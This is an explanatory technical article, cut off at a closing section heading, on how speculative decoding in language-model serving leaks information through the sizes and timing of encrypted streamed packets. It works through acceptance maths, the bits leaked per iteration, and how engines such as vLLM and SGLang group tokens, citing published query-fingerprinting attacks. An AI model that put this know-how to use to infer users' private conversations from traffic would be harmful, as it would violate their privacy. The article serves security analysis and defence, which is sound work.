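# Speculative decoding as a side channel: what fast language-model serving reveals, and what hiding it costs

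## How language models are served and what speculative decoding does

Speculative decoding makes large language models produce text faster. A fast component guesses the next few words of a response, and the large model checks all the guesses together instead of producing the words one by one. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias at Google Research described the method in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2023), and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind independently described it in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023). The software that companies use to run language models now offers it as a standard option.

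Speculative decoding changes the timing of the text without changing what the large model is likely to write. Predictable passages come out several words at a time, while unpredictable ones come out word by word. Someone who can measure this timing from outside may learn something about a conversation even though encryption hides its words. Security researchers use the term "side channel" for a leak of information through the size, timing or other behaviour of a system rather than through its intended output.

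### Why generating text is slow

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The serving software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so the runs must happen one at a time, and a response of 500 tokens takes 500 runs.

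Most of the time in each run is spent moving data. For every token, the processor has to read the model's weights, the billions of numbers it acquires in training, from memory again. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, NVIDIA's H100 chip needs about 24 milliseconds to read through its 80 gigabytes of memory once. A model that filled that memory could therefore write no more than about 42 tokens per second for one user, however fast the chip's arithmetic. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates that on Google's TPU v5e chip, with weights stored as 16-bit numbers, a run has to process about 240 tokens together before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck in the model's main layers. One user's response supplies only one token per run, so most of the chip's capacity for arithmetic goes unused.

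A model cannot generate several tokens of one response in parallel, because the fifth token's probabilities depend on the fourth token. But if something else supplies guesses for all the positions, the model can compute its probabilities at every position in one run, just as it processes a user's prompt. Chen and colleagues explain why this takes about as long as generating one token. The processor reads the weights once in either case. It also reads the stored intermediate results for the conversation so far, and a few guesses add little to those. When a large model is split across several chips, the chips must exchange messages, but the delay for small messages depends little on their size.

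Speculative decoding increases the total amount of arithmetic. *Why is Speculative Decoding Fast?* (Barrow, 2026) explains that, contrary to a common belief, checking a token takes no less computation than generating it, and the large model also does this work for guesses that it then rejects. Leviathan and colleagues calculate that guessing five tokens at a time, each with an 80% chance of acceptance, requires 1.63 times the arithmetic and gives 3.69 times the speed, if making the guesses takes no time or computation. The extra arithmetic is worthwhile as long as the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, which is less often the case on a busy server.

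### One iteration, step by step

The target model is the large model whose output the user is meant to receive. The drafter is whatever supplies the guesses, and the draft is the short run of tokens it proposes. The draft length, γ, is the number of tokens in a draft, typically between three and eight.

In each iteration, the drafter first proposes γ tokens. The target model then processes the whole draft in one run, computing its own probabilities at each drafted position and at the position after the draft. The serving software tests the drafted tokens from left to right and keeps them until one fails. It replaces the failed token with one chosen using the target model's probabilities, and discards all later tokens because the target model computed their probabilities assuming the failed token was in place. If every token passes, the software adds a bonus token using the probabilities at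 the extra position. The next iteration continues from the lengthened text.

The developers of vLLM, an open-source serving engine, illustrate this with the draft "sunny and warm outside" (vLLM, 2026). The target model accepts "sunny" and "and" but has "clear" where the draft has "warm", so "clear" replaces "warm" and "outside" is discarded. The table continues their example with two invented iterations, counting each word and the comma as one token.

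| Iteration | Draft | Accepted | Supplied by the target model | Tokens gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sunny and warm outside | sunny and | "clear", replacing "warm" | 3 |
| 2 | with a light breeze | with a light breeze | a comma, as the bonus token | 5 |
| 3 | but cold by evening | none | "though", replacing "but" | 1 |

The target model produced nine tokens in three runs, where ordinary generation would have needed nine. The number of tokens from each run, in order (3, 5, 1), is the speculation trace of the response so far. Each iteration yields at least one token and at most γ + 1, which is five here. In a real example from Leviathan and colleagues, a 97-million-parameter target model generated a 38-token sentence about the Japanese stock market in nine runs, with a 6-million-parameter model as drafter.

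At temperature zero, a drafted token passes if it is the target model's most probable token. At higher temperatures, the software compares the probabilities the two models gave the token. It always accepts the token if the target model's probability is at least as high as the drafter's. Otherwise it accepts the token only some of the time, according to a formula given in the next section. Leviathan and colleagues proved that text produced this way follows exactly the probabilities of the target model running alone, whichever drafter is used. In practice, rounding causes small deviations, and some engines deliberately allow larger ones. NVIDIA's *Speculative Decoding*, a documentation page for its TensorRT-LLM engine, describes an optional looser test for the "thinking" phase of reasoning models, under which a drafted token can pass if it is among the target model's leading candidates.

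The guarantee covers the text, not how long it takes to generate. Chen and colleagues tested the method on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that needed 14.1 milliseconds per token on its own, with a 4-billion-parameter drafter that needed 1.8. With four-token drafts and some randomness in the choice of tokens, the average fell to 7.52 milliseconds per token on a summarisation task and 5.73 on programming problems. They suspect that code went faster partly because it contains many common sequences that a small model can guess. The same two models on the same hardware therefore ran at noticeably different speeds depending on what they were writing. This is harmless in a benchmark, but it could reveal something about the subject of private text.

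### Kinds of drafter

The drafter determines which passages count as predictable, so it also affects the trace. Much of the experimental evidence on leakage comes from *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues at the University of Toronto, 2024), which reports attacks on four quite different drafting schemes.

BiLD drafts with a separate small model. The Toronto group used TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, as the drafter and a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 as the target. Drafts succeed where the small model's prediction is as good as the large one's.

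Lookahead decoding, or LADE, needs no second model. It keeps a table of n-grams, short runs of consecutive tokens, that the target model generates alongside the response. When a token that starts a stored n-gram appears in the output, LADE uses that n-gram as the draft. Production engines have a simpler, related method, which Gordic describes in *Inside vLLM*. The software takes the last few tokens, looks for the same sequence earlier in the text, and proposes the tokens that followed it. This works well when a response repeats its source, as in editing a document or code.

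REST drafts text by searching a store of existing text or code for passages that match the current output and retrieving what comes next. When several continuations fit, as they often do, REST arranges them as a tree, and the target model checks all the branches in one run. The store in the Toronto experiments held 120,000 chatbot conversations, which may themselves be worth stealing.

EAGLE adds a small prediction network trained for one particular target model. This network uses both the text and the target model's internal representations of it. The current version, EAGLE-3, takes these representations from layers near the beginning, middle and end of the target model, according to vLLM. Multi-token prediction (MTP) is similar, but the model's developer provides the extra prediction layers, usually as part of the model. Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4 come with MTP drafters, according to LMSYS's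 *The next generation of speculative decoding* (2026). EAGLE and MTP draft one token at a time, while a newer design called DFlash predicts the whole draft in a single run. DSpark adds a light correction so that neighbouring tokens fit together.

In 2026, the documentation pages of two open-source production engines, vLLM's *Speculative Decoding* and SGLang's *Speculative Decoding*, list EAGLE, MTP, small draft models and n-gram lookup. NVIDIA lists the same methods for TensorRT-LLM. Both open-source engines have since added DFlash, and vLLM also supports DSpark. Small draft models reached vLLM's current engine only in January 2026, when Ruiz (2026) reported contributing the code in *Up to 3.55x Faster*. vLLM's *speculative decoding* posts now announce new open models, including Mistral Large 4, with speculation working on the day of release.

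BiLD, LADE and REST do not appear on any of the three documentation pages. The experiments on those schemes therefore used research code, and only the EAGLE results concern a drafter that operators can switch on in a standard engine. The principles still apply to standard engines, which offer small-model drafting and n-gram lookup in other forms, but a leakage rate measured on LADE cannot be taken as the rate for vLLM's n-gram option.

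### Streaming, encryption and batching

Chat services usually stream a response, sending it in pieces while the model is still writing so that the user can start reading right away. The pieces travel as network packets. If the server sends each iteration's tokens as soon as it has them, an iteration that yields five tokens will tend to produce a larger packet than one that yields a single token.

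Providers encrypt these packets, so no one between the server and the user can read their contents. Encryption does not hide when a packet passed or, unless the sender adds padding, roughly how much data it held. Wei and colleagues assume the attacker is a malicious internet provider or a compromised router. Such a network eavesdropper can record packet sizes and inter-arrival times, the delays between consecutive packets.

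Servers also process requests from many users at once. Reading the weights is the slow part of a run, but the server can read them once to produce a token for every user in a batch. In continuous batching, which Gordic describes, the engine updates the batch after every run, so new requests can join while others are still in progress.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured the effect of serving more users at once on NVIDIA's B300 chip, using a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, without speculative decoding. Going from one user to sixteen raised the chip's total output from 445 to 2,346 tokens per second, but it also increased each user's wait between tokens from 2.15 to 6.35 milliseconds.

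Batching makes packet times harder to interpret, because a pause may reflect other people's requests rather than the text under observation. Packet sizes are not affected in the same way. Batching also means that a co-tenant, another customer whose requests run on the same server, can in principle detect other customers' activity from the timing of their own responses.

### Side channels and the comparison with Spectre

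Speculative decoding leaks information only if the pattern of accepted and rejected tokens depends on what the user asked or what the model answered, and someone who is not supposed to know the text can observe that pattern or a good substitute for it. A defence can target either condition. *Speedbumps* (2026) studies a separate attack, in which someone designs inputs that make speculation inefficient. This reduces the operator's throughput but need not reveal anyone's text.

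The nearest precedent for this leak comes from processors, which also gave Leviathan and colleagues the idea for speculative decoding. A processor that reaches a fork in a program predicts which branch the program will take, runs ahead, and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. Spectre, an attack that Kocher and colleagues described in 2019, showed that discarded work leaves traces in the processor's timing, from which an attacker can recover secret data that the processor touched while running ahead. Wei and colleagues draw the parallel with speculative decoding. Both systems discard wrong guesses and still deliver a correct result, and in both an outsider can measure how accurate the guesses were. But a Spectre attacker steers the processor into reading off-limits memory and recovers its contents, while an eavesdropper on speculative decoding gets only the number of tokens per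 iteration when drafting and checking both happen on one server, and has to infer the text from that. The parallel is much closer when a user's device drafts and a cloud server checks, because the discarded guesses themselves then cross the network. In an experiment in *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026), all six digits of a secret code reached the cloud inside rejected drafts in 5 of 48 sessions, although the code never appeared in an answer.

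## What the pattern of accepted and rejected tokens reveals

The number of tokens an iteration yields depends on how closely the drafter's predictions match the target model's at that point in the text, and the acceptance rule determines the exact relationship.

### The acceptance rule

At each position, the target model gives every possible next token x a probability p(x), and the drafter gives it a probability q(x). Temperature and similar settings are already folded into both numbers. (The letters follow Leviathan and colleagues; Chen and colleagues use them the other way round.) The drafter picks a token at random according to q, and the serving software accepts it with probability

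min(1, p(x)/q(x)).

For example, a drafted token x passes half the time if the target model's probability for it, p(x), is half the drafter's, q(x). When a token fails, the software computes max(0, p(x) − q(x)) for every token, scales the results so that they add up to 1, and draws a replacement from that distribution. The replacement is therefore always a token to which the target model gave more probability than the drafter did.

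Suppose that only three words can follow "sunny and" in the weather example, with these invented probabilities:

| Token | Drafter (q) | Target model (p) | Output as accepted draft | Output as replacement | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| clear | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| cold | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

The drafter proposes "warm" 60% of the time, and the software accepts it in half of those cases. In the other half, or 30% of all cases, the software replaces "warm" with "clear" two times out of three and with "cold" otherwise. It always accepts "clear" and "cold" when the drafter proposes them. The last column matches the target model's probabilities exactly.

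The general proof follows the same steps. The chance that the drafter proposes x and the software accepts it is q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). Adding this up over all tokens gives the probability of acceptance, and the rest is the probability of rejection. Because the p(x) add up to 1, the probability of rejection equals the sum of max(0, p(x) − q(x)), which is also the number that the software divides by when it normalises the excess. The two cancel, so replacements contribute exactly max(0, p(x) − q(x)) to token x. The total is

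min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x).

The argument holds at every position, given the text before it, so the whole response follows the target model's distribution.

The proof also shows that the probability of acceptance is 1 minus the total variation distance between p and q. This distance is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and equals half the sum of |p(x) − q(x)| over all tokens. It is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when no token has a nonzero probability in both. In the example the differences are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the distance is 0.3 and the probability of acceptance is 0.7.

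Some drafters, such as n-gram lookup, propose a single token without giving any probabilities. In that case q puts all its weight on the proposed token, and the probability of acceptance is the target model's probability for that token, as *Look Back, Draft Ahead* (2026) shows. If a lookup table always proposed "warm", its proposal would be accepted 30% of the time. *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026) describes the same test for drafters that do compute probabilities, where it saves the work of comparing with q.

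### What the rule leaves open

The proof does not constrain the number of tokens per iteration. With a draft length of four, a perfect drafter yields five tokens every time and a useless one yields one, but the responses follow the same distribution. When Chen and colleagues tested their implementation on programming problems, Chinchilla solved 47.0% with speculative decoding and 45.1% without it, which they count as parity. This kind of test compares text quality, so it would not detect a leak through the token counts.

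An operator cannot stop rejections from depending on the text by adopting a more lenient rule that keeps the output exact. In *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved that, with drafts of unlimited length, the expected number of rejections in a response is the sum of the total variation distances at all its positions. They also proved that no other exact accept-or-replace rule that checks one draft at a time has fewer rejections on average. In their simulation of 50-token responses, the formula gave 16.41 rejections, and the average over 5,000 runs converged to that figure. An operator could even out the pattern by rejecting tokens that would otherwise pass, but this would slow responses.

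Other systems accept more tokens by no longer matching the target model's output distribution exactly. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists BiLD among these relaxed methods. The link between acceptance and total variation distance therefore does not strictly apply to BiLD, although its token counts also vary with the text.

### The token count as a signal

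With a draft length of γ, the number of tokens N that one iteration yields ranges from 1 to γ + 1, so it carries at most log₂(γ + 1) bits of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For a draft length of four, the limit is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Identifying one of 50 equally likely questions takes about 5.64 bits, so an eavesdropper would need at least three iterations even if the counts contained no noise.

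Longer drafts raise the limit. *Ceiling-Clipped Acceptance Histograms Indicate Stranded Speed-up in Block-Diffusion Speculative Decoding* (Wu, 2026) examines drafters that work in blocks of 16, which gives 16 possible counts and a limit of 4 bits. Wu retrained them for blocks of 24 to gain speed, and this also raises the limit to 4.58 bits. For a tree-shaped draft, the length of the longest branch replaces γ.

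How close an eavesdropper can get to this limit depends on how likely each count is. Leviathan and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that every drafted token has the same probability α of passing, independently of the others. An iteration then yields exactly k tokens, for k up to γ, if the first k − 1 drafted tokens pass and the next one fails, which has probability α^(k−1) · (1 − α). It yields γ + 1 tokens if the whole draft passes, which has probability α^γ.

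The mean follows from a shortcut. An iteration yields at least k tokens whenever the first k − 1 drafted tokens pass, which has probability α^(k−1). Adding these probabilities for every k from 1 to γ + 1 gives

1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α).

With γ = 4, the mean is 3.36 tokens for α = 0.8 and 1.94 tokens for α = 0.5. The table gives the full distributions. Its last column shows how strongly each count favours α = 0.8 over α = 0.5.

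| Tokens in the iteration | Probability if α = 0.8 | Probability if α = 0.5 | Evidence for 0.8, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.500 | −1.32 |
| 2 | 0.160 | 0.250 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 0.128 | 0.125 | +0.03 |
| 4 | 0.102 | 0.063 | +0.71 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.063 | +2.71 |

### Separating evidence from noise

Entropy measures how unpredictable a quantity is. For α = 0.8, the entropy of N is about 2.13 bits, close to the limit of 2.32. Each iteration can leak less than 2.13 bits about the conversation, because N also varies with the software's random draws. If every question led to an acceptance rate of exactly 0.8 at every position, N would be just as unpredictable, but all of its variation would come from those draws, and an observer would learn nothing about the question from the trace.

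An eavesdropper needs token counts that are more likely under one explanation than under another. The last column of the table gives the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so each bit of evidence doubles the odds. A five-token iteration is 6.6 times as likely at an acceptance rate of 0.8 as at 0.5, which is 2.71 bits of evidence for 0.8. A one-token iteration is 1.32 bits of evidence for 0.5. The average evidence per iteration for the true rate, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is about 0.82 bits if that rate is 0.8 and 0.60 bits if it is 0.5.

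Under the same assumptions, evidence from successive iterations adds up. Moving from even odds to a thousand to one takes about ten bits of evidence, or about twelve iterations at 0.82 bits each. By then the model would have written about 40 tokens, a sentence or two.

If an eavesdropper initially considers the two rates equally likely, the first count has an entropy of 2.16 bits. Only 0.16 bits of that is information about which rate applies, and the rest is noise.

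A gap between 0.8 and 0.5 is also much larger than some of the measured differences between subjects. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (Abdellatif, 2026) used TinyLlama to draft for a compressed version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, nearly the same pair that the Toronto group used for BiLD. Across 200 prompts and almost 100,000 drafted tokens, the average probability of acceptance was 0.565 for casual chat, 0.538 for code, 0.532 for arithmetic word problems and 0.518 for algebra. Under the constant-rate model with γ = 4, each iteration would provide only about 0.013 bits of evidence for distinguishing the chat rate from the algebra rate. Collecting ten bits would take around 750 iterations, or a response of more than 1,600 tokens.

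The average acceptance rate can therefore be a poor guide to the subject of a conversation. The order of the counts gives an eavesdropper more information. The traces (3, 5, 1) and (1, 3, 5) have the same average, but an eavesdropper who has recorded the first for a known question can tell that the second does not match. Even two questions on the same subject, with the same overall acceptance rate, can have quite different traces.

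### When acceptance is not constant

In real text the acceptance rate changes from token to token, and Leviathan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of a constant rate is an approximation. For one summarisation setup, their formula predicted a 2.4-fold speedup, but they measured a 3.1-fold speedup. They attribute the larger discrepancies partly to this assumption and partly to differences in how well they optimised the software.

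An uneven acceptance rate raises the mean number of tokens per iteration. If half of all iterations fell in passages with an acceptance rate of 1 and half in passages with a rate of 0.6, the overall rate would still be 0.8, but the mean would be 3.65 tokens instead of the 3.36 expected from a uniform rate.

Abdellatif's measurements suggest that the variation is large. The acceptance probability had a standard deviation of about 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.50 for a quantity between 0 and 1 with the same average, so many drafted tokens must have been either almost certain to be accepted or almost certain to be rejected. The figures include alternative branches of draft trees, which probably widens the spread. Even so, they indicate that much of the variation in N comes from the text rather than chance. This helps an eavesdropper, because this variation will reappear whenever the model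 writes the same text again.

Wu found another pattern that averages hide. When a drafter fills a block in one pass, the target model often accepts the entire block, which produces a spike at the maximum count. Wu cites a test on mathematics problems in which this happened in 35.7% of iterations with blocks of eight. The maximum count means only that the predictable stretch was at least as long as the block. A longer stretch shows up as several full blocks in a row.

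### What raises acceptance

Acceptance is high where the drafter and the target model agree, most obviously because the wording is predictable. Chen and colleagues give the example of a common line of Python, "for i in range(len(arr)):". They add that code often breaks into shorter tokens, which are easier to guess, and that the temperature setting in their code test sharpened both models' probabilities.

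Even a very simple drafter gets some tokens accepted. Leviathan and colleagues used a bigram model, which predicts each token from the previous token alone, to draft for an 11-billion-parameter translation model, and about one in five of its guesses were accepted. Acceptance also varies within a phrase. In Abdellatif's chat prompts, it rose slightly from 0.567 for the first drafted token to 0.588 for the third. Abdellatif attributes the rise to the first word limiting how both models can continue.

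Copied text has a similar effect when the drafter uses n-gram lookup. If a user asks for a small change to a long document, a run of fully accepted drafts followed by a few rejections may reveal where the edit falls. A small draft model that doesn't use the earlier copy may predict the same passage poorly.

Which tokens are rejected also depends on what each model has learned. If both models have learned the answer to a question, the drafter can supply the words that contain it, but if only the larger model has, rejections are likely at those words.

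Acceptance depends on more than how predictable the text is to the target model. In Abdellatif's experiment, chat had the highest acceptance of the four kinds of text even though it also had the highest entropy, meaning that the target model spread its probability most widely. Abdellatif attributes this to stock conversational phrases to which both models give high probability. In algebra, the target model was somewhat more certain, but the small drafter often failed to predict the right number or symbol. Across individual tokens, the correlation between entropy and acceptance was negative but weak, between −0.15 and −0.20.

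Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?*, found a clearer relationship between entropy and tokens per iteration with newer drafters. They split ten benchmarks into low-entropy and high-entropy halves. With Qwen3-4B, a DFlash drafter and temperature zero, an iteration yielded an average of 5.37 tokens in the low-entropy half and 3.86 in the high-entropy half. The benchmarks with the lowest and highest entropy both consisted of programming tasks, so the split did not follow subject matter.

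These results make it hard to build a general table for translating counts into topics. Code was accepted more readily than news summaries in one experiment and less readily than chat in another, which used different models and drafters. To interpret a trace, an eavesdropper will usually need recordings from the same system or a close copy.

### Why low temperature makes the trace repeatable

Temperature changes the probabilities before the acceptance test. According to *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026), the software divides the logarithm of each probability by the temperature, then converts the results back into probabilities that add up to 1. Low temperatures increase the lead of the most probable token. At temperature zero, also called greedy decoding, that token receives all the probability.

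In the weather example, the drafter's most likely token is "warm" and the target model's is "clear". The probability of acceptance is 0.70 at temperature 1 and 0.45 at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero it is 0, because the drafter always proposes "warm" and the target model always rejects it. Where both models have the same most likely token, the probability of acceptance at temperature zero is 1. Acceptance at temperature zero is therefore not random, and the trace should be the same on every run if the model, the drafter, the draft length and the conversation so far stay the same. Any difference between two traces then reflects a difference between the conversations or the systems.

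In practice the trace is only nearly repeatable. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can affect the last digits of a sum. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast serving software chooses this order based on batch size. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can decide which one ranks first. The response then continues from a different token, and its trace changes too.

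*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports five runs of one prompt on Qwen3-8B, using the vLLM engine at temperature zero: alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and in a mixed batch of 128. Four of the outputs were identical, but the one from the batch of 8 diverged at token 58. Five runs are too few to show how often this happens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, and found that 32-bit arithmetic almost eliminated the variation seen with the usual 16-bit formats. Rounding can also change which token the drafter ranks first, in which case the trace changes even though the response does not.

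### How higher temperature blurs it

Above temperature zero, drafting a token, testing it, and drawing a replacement or bonus token all involve chance, so the same text can produce different traces. At temperature 1 in the weather example, "clear" appears in half of all runs. In three fifths of those runs it is an accepted draft token and the iteration continues, while in the rest it replaces a rejected "warm" and the iteration ends. *Efficient Adaptive Rejection Sampling for Accelerating Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "random rejection" for rejections unrelated to the proposed token's quality, and describes them as a particular problem where the target model is uncertain.

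The text also varies between runs. Once two runs choose different words, their later tokens differ and their counts no longer line up. An eavesdropper can partly compensate by recording many runs of each question, which gives a range of typical traces to compare with.

Separately, higher temperature usually lowers the average acceptance rate. With a 77-million-parameter drafter, Leviathan and colleagues found that the rate fell from 0.75 at temperature zero to 0.62 at temperature 1 for translation, and from 0.65 to 0.53 for summarisation. For a small general-purpose model, it barely changed, from 0.88 to 0.89. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reports that EAGLE-3's speed on programming problems fell from 87.5 tokens per second at temperature zero to 73.3 at 0.8. A uniformly lower rate would not hide anything by itself, because an eavesdropper could record traces at the same temperature for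 comparison.

Differences between texts also persist at a higher temperature. When Zhou and colleagues raised the temperature of both the drafter and the target model from 0 to 1, the DFlash averages fell from 5.37 to 4.69 tokens in the low-entropy half and from 3.86 to 3.19 in the high-entropy half, so the gap stayed at about 1.5 tokens.

Drafters that retrieve stored text may be less sensitive to temperature. *RACER* (2026), which describes a drafter of this kind, reports nearly constant speedups at different temperatures. The main exception was OpenPangu-7B answering from retrieved documents, where the speedup fell from 2.15 to 1.79 when the temperature rose from 0 to 0.5. If the model kept producing the same stored phrases, the speedup would stay steady and individual traces would repeat, but a steady speedup alone does not prove that they do.

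Wei and colleagues ran each of 50 medical questions through LADE twice at temperature 0.3 and compared the traces using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions. Traces of the same question scored between 0.9 and 1, and traces of different questions between 0.4 and 0.8, so the randomness at this temperature was too weak to hide which traces came from the same question. At higher temperatures, their attacks on LADE, BiLD and EAGLE became less accurate, but their attack on REST, the retrieval-based scheme, stayed about as accurate.

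## How the pattern becomes visible outside the server

A network eavesdropper can estimate a response's speculation trace from the size or timing of the messages that carry the text.

### From the processor to the network

Once the graphics processor has finished an iteration, the serving engine has a list of new tokens for each request. In vLLM's source code, an output processor then receives each request's new tokens in a single record. It converts them to text, checks for any phrase that should end the response, and puts the result in a queue for that user.

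The web server then wraps the text in an event, a short block of JSON data. OpenAI's *Streaming events* lists the other fields, including the author's role, any tool calls and the reason the model stopped. These fields change little from one event to the next, but they take up far more space than the text, which is only about four bytes for a typical English token. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) found that each token from Claude 3 came in its own wrapper of about 150 bytes. In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured wrappers of 102 bytes in DeepSeek's chatbot and 264 bytes in its API, the interface that other companies' software uses.

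TLS, the standard encryption protocol for web traffic, turns the event into an unreadable record. The record is longer than the event by a small, nearly constant amount, so a longer event still produces a longer record. The operating system then sends the record in one or more packets.

If the user turns streaming off, the server sends the whole response at the end. An eavesdropper can then observe only the response's total size and the total waiting time. These give a rough average speed, but not the order of the counts.

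### One message or several

A server can send all the tokens from an iteration in one message, and the number of tokens then affects the message's size. Or it can send a separate message for each token. These messages arrive in a burst, followed by a gap while the server works on the next iteration, and an eavesdropper can count the packets in each burst. A server can also put several single-token messages into one packet.

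The table shows these options for the weather example, whose trace was (3, 5, 1). It assumes a 250-byte wrapper, counts the space before each word as part of the token, and leaves out the bytes that encryption adds.

| New text | Tokens | One message per iteration | One message per token, sharing a packet | One packet per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny and clear | 3 | 266 bytes | 766 bytes | 256, 254, 256 bytes |
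| with a light breeze, | 5 | 271 bytes | 1,271 bytes | 255, 252, 256, 257, 251 bytes |
| though | 1 | 257 bytes | 257 bytes | 257 bytes |

With one message per iteration, the wrapper appears only once, so the five-token packet is only five bytes longer than the three-token packet. A single long word can look like several short ones. For a sample response generated with LADE, Wei and colleagues found a correlation of 0.747 between packet size and token count, so token count accounts for a little over half of the variation in size. This is enough for query fingerprinting, because the attacker needs only sizes that recur when the same question is asked again, not exact token counts. Some of the remaining variation comes from word length, which other attacks exploit even without speculative decoding.

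The token count is much easier to infer when each token has its own wrapper. In an example from Zhang, Wu and colleagues, an 804-byte packet from DeepSeek's API is roughly three times the size of a 266-byte packet, and subtracting three 264-byte wrappers leaves 12 characters of text. DeepSeek's chatbot instead sent each token in a separate packet, but the bursts of packets gave the same trace, (1, 3, 2, 1). The traces also reflected the layout of the response. Packets with three tokens often contained a line break and the number of a list item, which DeepSeek's extra prediction layers can presumably predict easily.

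### What the main engines send

vLLM sends one message per iteration by default. A benchmark by Ruiz is consistent with the code. Messages arrived an average of 61.5 milliseconds apart, while the average time per token was 21.75 milliseconds. The ratio of these figures is 2.83, almost exactly the average number of tokens per iteration, 2.85.

For their attack on a remote vLLM server, Wei and colleagues made vLLM send each token in a separate packet, as ChatGPT did, so that they could compare their method with an earlier timing attack. They then calculated a size for each group of tokens by adding up the sizes of packets that arrived within 55 milliseconds of each other. If these sums included the wrappers, each extra token added far more bytes than it would on an unmodified vLLM server, so the token counts may have been easier to recover. The window would also combine neighbouring iterations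 on a server that completes them in less than 55 milliseconds.

SGLang also appears to send one message per iteration, though the evidence is less direct. Its server documentation gives a default streaming interval of one token, so any iteration produces enough text for a message. Code in Dynamo, an NVIDIA system that coordinates inference engines, takes the new tokens from each SGLang update as a group. Zhang, Wu and colleagues also put SGLang in the same category as vLLM, although they tested only vLLM. Depending on a setting, each SGLang update contains either the new tokens or the entire response so far. If an operator forwards the entire response each time, an eavesdropper has to subtract each message's size from the next one's.

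The best available evidence about TensorRT-LLM comes from documentation for a sister product, TensorRT Edge-LLM, which runs on embedded devices. NVIDIA's *Streaming Output* explains that Edge-LLM delivers a chunk of text after every iteration by default, and that speculative decoding can put extra tokens in a chunk. TensorRT-LLM may well do the same, but the Edge-LLM documentation does not establish that it does.

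### What distorts the signal

In newer vLLM code, the engine combines outputs if the web server falls behind, which can hide the boundaries between iterations. Merging the first two iterations of the weather example would produce an eight-token message. With a draft length of four, no single iteration can yield eight tokens, so an eavesdropper who estimated the count accurately would notice the merge. But if iterations of one and three tokens merged, the message would look like an ordinary four-token iteration.

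Operators can also group tokens deliberately by raising the streaming interval. With an interval of four, vLLM sends the first token immediately and then waits until at least four new tokens are ready. In the middle of a response, a trace of (3, 5, 1) would become an eight-token message, and the last token would wait for the next message. Network software also sometimes puts several messages in one packet. Carlini and Nasr found this in Claude's traffic and corrected for it by estimating the number of tokens from the packet's size.

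Some grouping of tokens into packets has little to do with speculation. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that 98% of packets from the GPT-4o API contained two tokens. An eavesdropper who treated each of those packets as one iteration would learn almost nothing about which guesses succeeded.

A proxy between the server and the user can change the pattern again. Test code for Apache's APISIX, a gateway that companies place in front of language models, includes a setting for how often the gateway forwards text. At zero, the gateway forwards each chunk immediately, while a longer interval lets chunks accumulate. An application's own web server can instead separate grouped tokens. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that common chatbot software sends tokens to the user one by one even if the model provider has grouped or padded them. The provider's protection then covers only the connection to the application,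 so an eavesdropper near the user sees individual tokens.

Timing is subject to all of these distortions and more. The gap between two messages includes batching delays, the time for drafting and checking, and network travel time. A network delay can also split a burst in two or merge two bursts. Over time, the provider may change its hardware or software. Carlini and Nasr found that timing patterns recorded for GPT-4 became gradually less useful over a month, while those for Claude 3 remained reliable.

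These delays don't add bytes to a message. TCP, the protocol that normally carries web traffic, numbers the bytes it sends, and TLS leaves those numbers readable, so an eavesdropper can use them to put packets back in order and ignore repeats. Size is therefore usually a steadier signal than timing, and in Wei and colleagues' comparison it identified questions far more accurately.

Load can still affect size indirectly if the server changes how much it drafts. DSpark, the drafter that both vLLM and SGLang now support, gives each drafted token a confidence score. According to *Adaptive Verification in vLLM* (vLLM, 2026), the engine multiplies the scores along a draft to estimate each token's chance of being accepted. It then checks only the likeliest tokens across all requests, and load determines how many it checks.

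Suppose one request has five drafted tokens, each with a confidence of 0.95, and another has a first drafted token with a confidence of 0.6. The fifth token of the first draft has an estimated survival chance of 0.95⁵, or 0.77, so it takes priority over the second request's first token. A busy server might therefore check none of the second draft, and that request would gain only one token, fewer than on a quiet server. Its packet sizes would depend partly on what other users' responses contained. LMSYS's *DSpark in SGLang* (2026) describes a similar confidence-based length for each request. Wei and colleagues simulated a busy server by changing only the iteration times, so their test could not detect this effect.

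### Counts that the software reports directly

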